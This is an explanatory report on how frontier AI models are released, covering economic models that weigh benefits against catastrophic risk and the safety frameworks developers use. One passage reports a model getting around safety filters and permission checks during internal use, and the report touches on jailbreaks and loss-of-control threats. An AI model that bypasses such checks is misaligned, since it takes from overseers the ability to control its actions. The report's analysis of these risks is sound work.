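# Deciding When to Release Powerful AI: Benefits, Catastrophic Risk, and Whether Companies or Governments Set the Pace

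## What releasing a powerful AI model involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. Such models write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company that builds one, its developer, has to decide whether to release it, which means making it available to people outside the company, and if so when, to whom and with what protections. A release can speed up research and make skilled work cheaper for a great many people. It also carries some catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or comparable damage. (Laws that use that term set their own thresholds.)

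Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and China's DeepSeek train the models and usually run them as well. Chip firms like Nvidia make the processors, and cloud firms rent out data centers full of them. Few developers can do without these suppliers. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Some US states, including California and New York, have passed laws on how developers must handle severe risks.

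### From the end of training to the public

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, went through most of the steps that releasing a frontier model can involve. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same trained model with looser restrictions.

Training has two stages. The developer first feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, then refines it with examples and feedback until it behaves as an assistant should. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, a long document on tests and risks published at launch, the model's knowledge runs to June 2026. At most three months therefore passed between the end of training and the release.

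When training ends, only the developer can stop the model. It can still undo nearly everything by retraining, shelving or deleting the model, but it can't undo a theft. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that merely storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security threat. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centers could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

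Then the company's own staff start to use the model. The safety lab Apollo Research defines this stage, called internal deployment, as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They use such models to write code and run experiments, including experiments that go into the next model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Managers can end internal deployment quickly, but they can't so easily take back the code and research results that the model has already contributed.

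Delaying a model's public release does not limit its use inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on how to intervene before an AI system could take over, warns that action aimed at the public launch would probably come too late. It also argues that delay does harm, because a wide gap between the models inside companies and those outside leaves society less able to understand what is coming and react to it.

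Safety testing overlaps with internal use. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, on versions with and without protections, and gave outside evaluators access to some versions. The developer largely decides whether those evaluators include a government body. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute tested the models' hacking abilities and the strength of their protections. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. By November, the institute's tests were back in the system card for Mythos 5.2.

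Pre-release review is the testing of a model by a government body before the public can use it. In the United States, it has so far rested on agreements with developers. Microsoft, Google and xAI signed theirs with CAISI on May 5, 2026, according to the website Enterprise DNA. A tester without legal powers can warn a developer but cannot force it to act. The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

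Developers often use staged access, giving a model to selected partners first and to others later. Anthropic takes a related approach with Mythos 5.1, offering it only to people and organizations it has vetted, such as life scientists who pass a verification program. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can cut off a partner who misbehaves. The partner still keeps whatever it has already learned, such as a promising molecule or a vulnerability in someone's software.

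Anthropic then made Fable 5.1 generally available through its own apps and through an interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. Millions of people may now use the model, but Anthropic still has a good deal of control over it. As Zhang points out, the developer can update the filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke access or shut it down entirely. A cloud firm that hosts the model could in principle switch it off too, and governments have shown that they can force a developer to withdraw a model. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models under government directives. But a shutdown can't take back the answers people have already received, and it doesn't affect other models that have learned from those answers. In this process, called distillation,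 developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student keeps what it has learned even after the teacher is shut down.

Anthropic stops at this point with its Claude models. Other developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint paper by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a company can always open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual misusers, but determined ones will find another copy. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or make them install a fix, and anyone with the skill can retrain it to remove its protections. However, Tse and colleagues add that the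 largest models need so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

### What a release can bring and what it can cost

Powerful AI models have already brought benefits in several fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations (moving a large program to a new language or system). In medicine, Anthropic reported at the launch of Mythos 5 that its protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In cyberdefense, the clearest case is Mozilla, which used a Mythos model to find and patch 271 bugs in its Firefox browser. Prices have also fallen. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*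 (2026) reported that in September Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. Two months later, the more capable Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40, a fifth less.

Most of these gains came before the public had the model in question. The black hole results and the migrations date from pre-release testing, the drug designers worked at Anthropic, and Mozilla had access to a model that was not generally available. So holding a model back still allows some of its benefits, but they don't reach hospitals or small software firms outside the developer's partner programs, or customers who would gain from a lower price.

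Among the severe harms, cyberattacks have the most concrete evidence. A Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit, a piece of working attack code, for a flaw in the core of the Windows operating system, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The model didn't discover the flaw, which was already public, but its speed matters because attackers with such a tool could use a newly disclosed flaw before defenders have time to install a patch.

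The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could replace scarce expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could give someone with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. A test of its successor, Mythos 5.2, shows how close that judgment is. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

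Loss of control is the harm least like anything that has happened so far. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Related behavior has occurred on a small scale. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model getting around safety filters and faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In those cases the model was completing a user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal. The company still raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

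### The terms of the weighing

A release has large effects that economists call externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the one who decides, such as the harm from factory smoke. A developer collects the revenue from a model and might face lawsuits and a ruined reputation after a disaster, but most victims of an engineered epidemic would have no connection to the company. Benefits also reach outsiders. People who browse with Firefox are safer because of Mozilla's work with Mythos, though most of them have never paid Anthropic. A company that considers only its own gains and losses could therefore release a model too early or, in principle, hold back one that the world would be better off having.

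A release can be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. If three models already explain how to break into a certain kind of server, releasing a fourth that does so adds little risk. The idea is sensible, but Zhang notes that people who compare risks this way need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish, and every release moves the baseline for the next one. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

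Developers try to make a released model harder to misuse by adding safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and checks on who the user is. Fable 5 came with classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic considered the model's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to jailbreak, which means getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Tight filters also hinder honest users, and Anthropic acknowledged that those on Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless work.

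Developers usually set rules for when to add such measures in a safety framework, a document that describes how they will test their models for severe risks and what must be in place before release. Most frameworks use "if-then" commitments. If tests show that a model has passed a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability, the company must strengthen its safeguards or wait. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a METR survey, lists twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of the frameworks include conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. The companies wrote these rules themselves, and all twelve frameworks provide for later changes.

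### Five decisions that set the pace

The pace of release is how soon after it is built a model reaches each group of users, and how quickly the next one follows. People often speak of it as one speed that somebody controls. In practice it comes out of five decisions:

1. To train. The developer commits money, chips and months of work, and largely fixes how capable the next model will be.
2. To use internally. The company begins to gain from the model, and work on its successor may speed up, while outsiders see little of either.
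3. To give partners access. Someone has to choose who counts as trustworthy and how long a head start they get.
4. To release publicly. This includes the choice of safeguards and the choice between keeping the weights on a server and publishing them.
5. To withdraw. The option lasts only as long as the weights have stayed under the developer's control.

Different parties may control different decisions. A government that can delay a public launch may have no say over internal use, and a company that is free to launch a model may depend on a chip supplier to train one. The formal rules may also not show who decides. If companies need official consent to release a model even though no statute requires it, the result is de facto licensing. The question is therefore whether companies or governments actually make each of the five decisions, and whether those who make them give proper weight to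 the benefits and to the risks that other people would bear.

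## Weighing large benefits against a small chance of catastrophe

Economists usually handle a choice like this with expected value: they multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a release can end in only two ways. Either people get the benefits of the AI, or it kills everyone. Write p for the probability that it kills everyone, V₁ for the value of the future with the AI and V₀ for the value of the future without it, and count extinction as zero. Releasing is then the better choice if

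(1 − p) × V₁ > V₀

or, put another way, if p is smaller than 1 − V₀/V₁. If the AI would make the future twice as good, any risk below 50% passes. If it would make the future 1% better, the risk has to stay below about 1%.

So the rule can justify enormous risks or hardly any, depending on how much the AI would improve people's lives. That is hard to judge from wealth alone, because being 50 times richer does not make anyone 50 times better off.

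### What a fortune is worth

An extra $1,000 matters more to a person who lives on $10,000 a year than to a millionaire. Economists use a number, g, to describe how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person gets richer. When g is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When g is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when g is 3, a quarter as much.

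For a worked example, let the value of a year of life be

6 + (c^(1−g) − 1) / (1 − g)

where c is consumption and today's level is 1. (For g = 1, the fraction becomes the natural logarithm of c.) The 6 comes from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A typical American figure for the value of a life is about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that makes $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes.

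Suppose AI multiplies everyone's consumption by 50, roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. With g = 1, the value of a year rises from 6 to 9.91, so the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − 6/9.91, or about 39%. With g = 2, the value rises only to 6.98 and the limit falls to 14%. With g = 3, the value rises to 6.50 and the limit is 8%. Consuming even more would barely change the last two limits. When g is 2, the value of a year can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth could not justify a risk above one in seven.

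The example leaves out future generations, the possibility that AI lets people live longer, and harms short of extinction, such as an epidemic that kills 100 million people. It also assumes that consumption would stay constant without AI. Some of these simplifications make the example too cautious and others make it too bold. Economists have built models that address several of them.

### Growth against extinction

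Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with a model in which society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. The best policy is to run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a risk of 1% a year, that ratio is 10. The value of a year of life is 6 today and rises as people get richer, so society should run the AI until that value reaches 10 and then stop.

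With g = 1 that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With g = 2 society stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has been 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of g. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and both are well within the range that reasonable people believe. Yet for g = 1, moving from the lower figure to the higher one changes the advice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all.

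His other model is closer to a release decision. Society adopts the AI once and for all, at a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about what AI brings, with the worked example for comparison. (Jones uses 1.01 in place of 1.)

| What AI brings | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
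|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: consumption times 50 | 39% | 14% | 8% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half as many deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With g = 2, infinite consumption justifies only half the risk that a 50-fold increase justifies in the worked example, because people in Jones's model get richer even without AI. Ordinary growth would eventually provide part of what AI offers, and extinction would end that growth too.

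The bottom row shows what happens if AI also saves lives. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the acceptable risk for g = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value in this model the way extra consumption does, so society is weighing the lives AI could save against the lives it could end. Anyone who uses the calculation to defend a bold release therefore has to argue mainly that AI will lower the death rate. A forecast of rapid growth is not enough unless g is close to 1, and Jones finds the results for that case unappealing because they imply that almost any gamble is worth taking if consumption could become infinite.

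Giving weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If people care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, because ordinary growth would eventually make people very rich and AI only makes that happen sooner. But if AI does lengthen lives, every later generation benefits too. In one of Jones's calculations, with infinite consumption and a very low discount rate (the rate at which future benefits count for less), the acceptable risk for g = 2 is 91%.

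Few people would accept that figure, perhaps partly because Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. But many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover, and Jones acknowledges that this view would lower the limits.

### From AI as a whole to a single release

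All these limits apply to AI as a whole, as if one decision settled whether the world gets it. A company deciding whether to release one model is weighing a much smaller benefit, because if it holds the model back, people can still use existing models and a competitor will probably release something similar before long.

Suppose a new model would make everyone 1% richer, and holding it back would deprive the world of that gain for half a year. On the scale of the worked example, that half-year of gain is worth 0.005, while 40 years of life as it is now are worth 240. The release passes the test only if it adds less than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction. Setting g to 1 or 3 gives nearly the same result, because the curvature has little effect on a gain as small as 1%.

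The risk in this calculation is the marginal risk, which may well be tiny too, especially if comparable models are already out. So the result doesn't show that companies release too much. But it does rule out the common argument that weighs the whole promise of AI, such as cures for cancer and an end to poverty, against the risk of a single launch. The benefit and the risk must both be the difference that one release makes, so it is equally wrong to weigh the whole danger of AI against the modest gains from one product.

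### The value of waiting

Most developers that don't release a model now can still release it later. Waiting may make the model safer, because the developer can use the time to test it, fix it and build better safeguards around it.

We return to the 50-fold gain with g = 2 and count 40 years without discounting. We assume that all the risk comes at the moment of release and that waiting a year would halve it. Releasing now is worth (1 − p) × 40 × 6.98. Waiting is worth 6 for the year at today's standard of living, plus (1 − p/2) × 39 × 6.98. The delay gives up 0.98, the difference between a rich year and an ordinary one, and is worthwhile if p is above about 0.7%. Releasing now is better than never releasing at any risk up to 14%, so between about 0.7% and 14%, waiting a year is the best of the three options.

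The result depends heavily on how much a year's delay reduces the risk. If the delay removes only a tenth of the risk, p has to be above 2.9% for waiting to be worthwhile. If it removes none, the threshold returns to 14%. The time horizon also matters. Over 400 years instead of 40, a delay that halves the risk is worthwhile once p is above about 0.07%.

This example leaves out people who would die while waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom centers his analysis on those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want AI far beyond human ability, and he deliberately leaves future generations aside. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but the disease will kill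 him if he does nothing.

In the simplest version of the calculation, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

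Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time. For a starting risk of 20%, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about eight months if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if it halves the risk each year. At a starting risk of 1%, launching immediately is best in both cases. Very slow progress also favors launching early, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Long delays are best when the danger is high and progress is slow but real. For example, a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting more than nine years.

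These results follow from the rule that waiting is better as long as another year of safety work saves more lives than ordinary causes of death take that year. On Bostrom's assumptions, with the risk halving every year, the best time to launch is when it has dropped to about 3.4%. But his model gives everybody the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which is too high for the near future. By his own count, 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. For short delays, then, the model overstates deaths during the wait roughly threefold. With the real death rate, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 1%, close to the 0.7% in the worked example.

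Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once the finished system exists, since researchers can then study the real thing and use it to help them. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": build quickly, then pause for some months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. For a company this would put the delay between internal use and public release, and it would leave the dangers of internal use in place. (Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire.)

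### Why faster progress can be a reason to wait

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious view for a different reason. Their planner is risk-neutral and simply adds up output and damages, so the caution doesn't depend on g. The planner is cautious because a technology is hard to abandon once it has been adopted.

In the paper's model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case it damages every sector that uses it. The more capable it has become, the greater the damage. Some sectors will also be unable to switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that students learn less.

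A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster still seems, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and how much it would then lose. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the planner allows adoption in the least dangerous sectors first and adds others as confidence grows. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

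Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when potential damages are large, a technology that improves faster should, after some point, spread more slowly. Faster improvement increases the damage a disaster would do. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

Bostrom draws nearly the opposite lesson from large benefits, mainly because people in his model can die while waiting for them. Acemoglu and Lensman model a household that never dies, so it still enjoys benefits that arrive two years late. In Bostrom's model, each person who dies during those two years loses a thousand years of life. Someone who thinks AI will mostly bring better software and cheaper services should find Acemoglu and Lensman's model a reasonable guide, while anyone who expects AI to cure aging within a decade or so will side with Bostrom, provided that only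 people now alive count.

Jones takes a middle position. His standard case assumes AI doubles the length of lives, while Bostrom's assumes it multiplies the remaining years by 35. That difference explains most of the gap between the risks of catastrophe they find acceptable, about 30% for Jones and 97% for Bostrom. Even Jones's assumption is generous for the frontier models of 2026. They speed up parts of drug design, but no one has shown that releasing one a few months earlier measurably lengthens lives.

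Acemoglu and Lensman's main model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not it uses the technology, so waiting does not slow learning. This assumption fits AI releases badly. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier warning that developers cannot fully anticipate, before deployment, how an AI model will interact with a complex environment. If some dangers appear only when a model is in use, delaying its release also delays learning about them.

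A limited trial can supply some of that evidence at less risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited consequences. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan likewise changes from a fixed launch date to a policy of launching if the tests go well and continuing to work if they don't. Testing brings the average launch forward by about two years in one of his scenarios and delays it by almost as much in another. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

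### Paying to make the risk smaller

Waiting is one way to reduce the risk from AI, and spending money is another. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it less dangerous.

He begins with the same value of a life, $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. He also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His central case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of which could be removed by spending. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which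 would still leave a risk of 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did very little to reduce it. The average is therefore a poor guide by itself, and the case for heavy spending depends on whether money can buy effective safety work.

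None of these figures includes any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that even without that value, ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They also argue that a democratic government could not base its policy on the distant future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

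### Nobody can measure p

The discussion so far assumes that p is known. In most areas of safety regulation, people can estimate it from experience. Drug regulators, for example, can recognize liver damage and count how often it follows a new medicine. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, and that clean record is weak evidence about the safety of models more capable than any before them.

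Carpenter and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than missing data. Assigning probabilities requires a list of what could go wrong, and nobody has a complete one for frontier AI. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

Expert judgment is a poor substitute for the missing probability. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites in his paper on spending, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75% for losing control of AI if companies develop it at full speed. These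 estimates don't all refer to the same event or period, but the highest is still more than 100 times the lowest. They also all concern AI in general, while a developer needs a figure for one model. Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned behavior as "low," but that rating can't be used in the formulas above because it might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

The usual reply is that a developer can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate p. A company that releases a model acts as if p were below some limit, and a company that holds one back acts as if p were above it. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people dispute it. This seems right, but it justifies only making an estimate, not trusting it, and giving the figure to a decimal place can make a guess look like a measurement.

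In practice the calculation is most useful for finding out which disagreements affect the decision. With the delay that halves the risk, someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 75% should both want to wait, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before deciding. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should want to release now. The disagreements that matter are whether the risk is above or below roughly 1% and whether a delay would really halve it.

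Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to improve the estimates. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs, updating them as the technology changes. US insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over a named street corner in Atlanta. The detail helps because weak links are easier to find in a specific story than in the phrase "AI catastrophe". Finding them can correct estimates that are too high or too low, but only for catastrophes that someone has imagined.

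### Who agreed to the gamble

Even with a better estimate of p, expected value is open to another objection. It adds together everyone's gains and losses without accounting for who bears them or whether those people agreed. Bostrom's heart patient decides about his own operation, but a company that releases a dangerous model imposes the risk on everyone, including people who have never heard of it.

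People's interests also differ. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors speed. Jones's model supports the same conclusion, since extra consumption is worth most to people who have little. But Bostrom and Jones both assume the benefits will reach these people. If the gains go mainly to the owners of AI companies, a poor farmer bears the same risk of death as the owners but gains very little.

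People also don't always want what is good for them according to a model. Haggstrom is 58, so Bostrom's reasoning gives him more cause than most to favor acceleration, yet in *Full speed ahead* he finds the case for it abhorrent under present circumstances. Someone might reasonably accept a risk for himself but object to anyone imposing it on his children.

A company's interest in its own survival is not much of a safeguard either. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a few percent risk of extinction could be rational for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even greater risk, because they would die too but consider only their own loss. Competition widens this gap between an actor's own loss and society's.

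### Fixed limits on risk

In other dangerous industries, regulators usually set a limit on risk in advance instead of asking the public to trust a new calculation for each product. American and European aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face, a limit of roughly one in two million a year.

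A fixed limit has advantages for AI. Once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and announced a launch date, its staff have a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable, and a limit set earlier is harder to loosen. The limit also gives each person some protection that no benefit to others can override, which partly answers the objection about consent. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe setting such criteria as a standard part of planning, before anyone analyzes the risks. They mention several proposals to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, but find that AI developers' emerging practices don't fully match established risk management and may even undermine it.

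The best-known numerical proposal for AI is far looser than these precedents. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that no frontier company should run more than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. That compounds to about 11% a year for each company. Per hour, it is more than 10,000 times the aviation figure, and the risk falls on all of humanity. People who believe the present course carries a 75% risk may still see this limit as a big improvement, while it would not constrain someone who believes the risk is 0.4%.

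In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates what it would take to meet a ceiling close to this one if the leading developer could delay no more than a year before a rival caught up. The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75%. The final model would start out 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Even with all of the company's computing power on safety, that would take at least 17 months. In the plan Gan studies, the company does safety research first and then develops the models at the usual full speed. By then it has more chips, so development needs a smaller share and the rest can still be used for safety research. The plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and for the first two years they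 get nothing.

If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator would then have to give up the ceiling or let the rival catch up. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

A fixed limit also ignores benefits. The nuclear standard, applied to AI as a whole, would be thousands of times stricter than any limit in Jones's table and might block a technology that saves far more lives than it endangers. Applying a fixed limit still requires an estimate of p. Aircraft engineers can test a part until it breaks and add up the failure rates, but an assessor who certifies that an AI model carries less than a 1% risk is relying on judgment. Developers have mostly avoided this difficulty by setting limits on what a model can do, which they can at least test,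 rather than on its probability of causing a catastrophe.

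## How developers write the weighing into their own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish safety frameworks, and each has rewritten its own at least once. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI's is the oldest, and the company is replacing it, according to an August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

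| Company | Version | Severe harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
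| Meta | 2, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although they are the severe harm with the most concrete evidence so far. The company filters hacking requests, but none of its four thresholds requires it to.

### Thresholds, tests and signatures

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

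OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of its three areas. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google uses "critical capability levels" and added a second set, "tracked capability levels", in April 2026. Meta starts from specific catastrophic outcomes and asks whether a model could help bring them about.

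OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Because these baselines stay fixed as new models are released, a model can cross either company's threshold even if others already have.

The tests have become less specific. Anthropic used to compare models with a list of required safeguards for each level, but now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and doesn't fix in advance which tests will be decisive. Anthropic (2026) explained this with an example from biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful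 models were available by the time such studies finished.

For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", controls on which trusted users can bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. For the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more than Anthropic itself promises in order to keep the risk low. This would probably include security close to level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies.

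OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, since such a model could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

In each case the company's own people make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google added a section on governance in April, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls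 the section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

### Where the benefits come in

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, which must explain whether their benefits justify their risks and, if so, why. Anthropic is making the same comparison that economists make with expected value, but without numbers.

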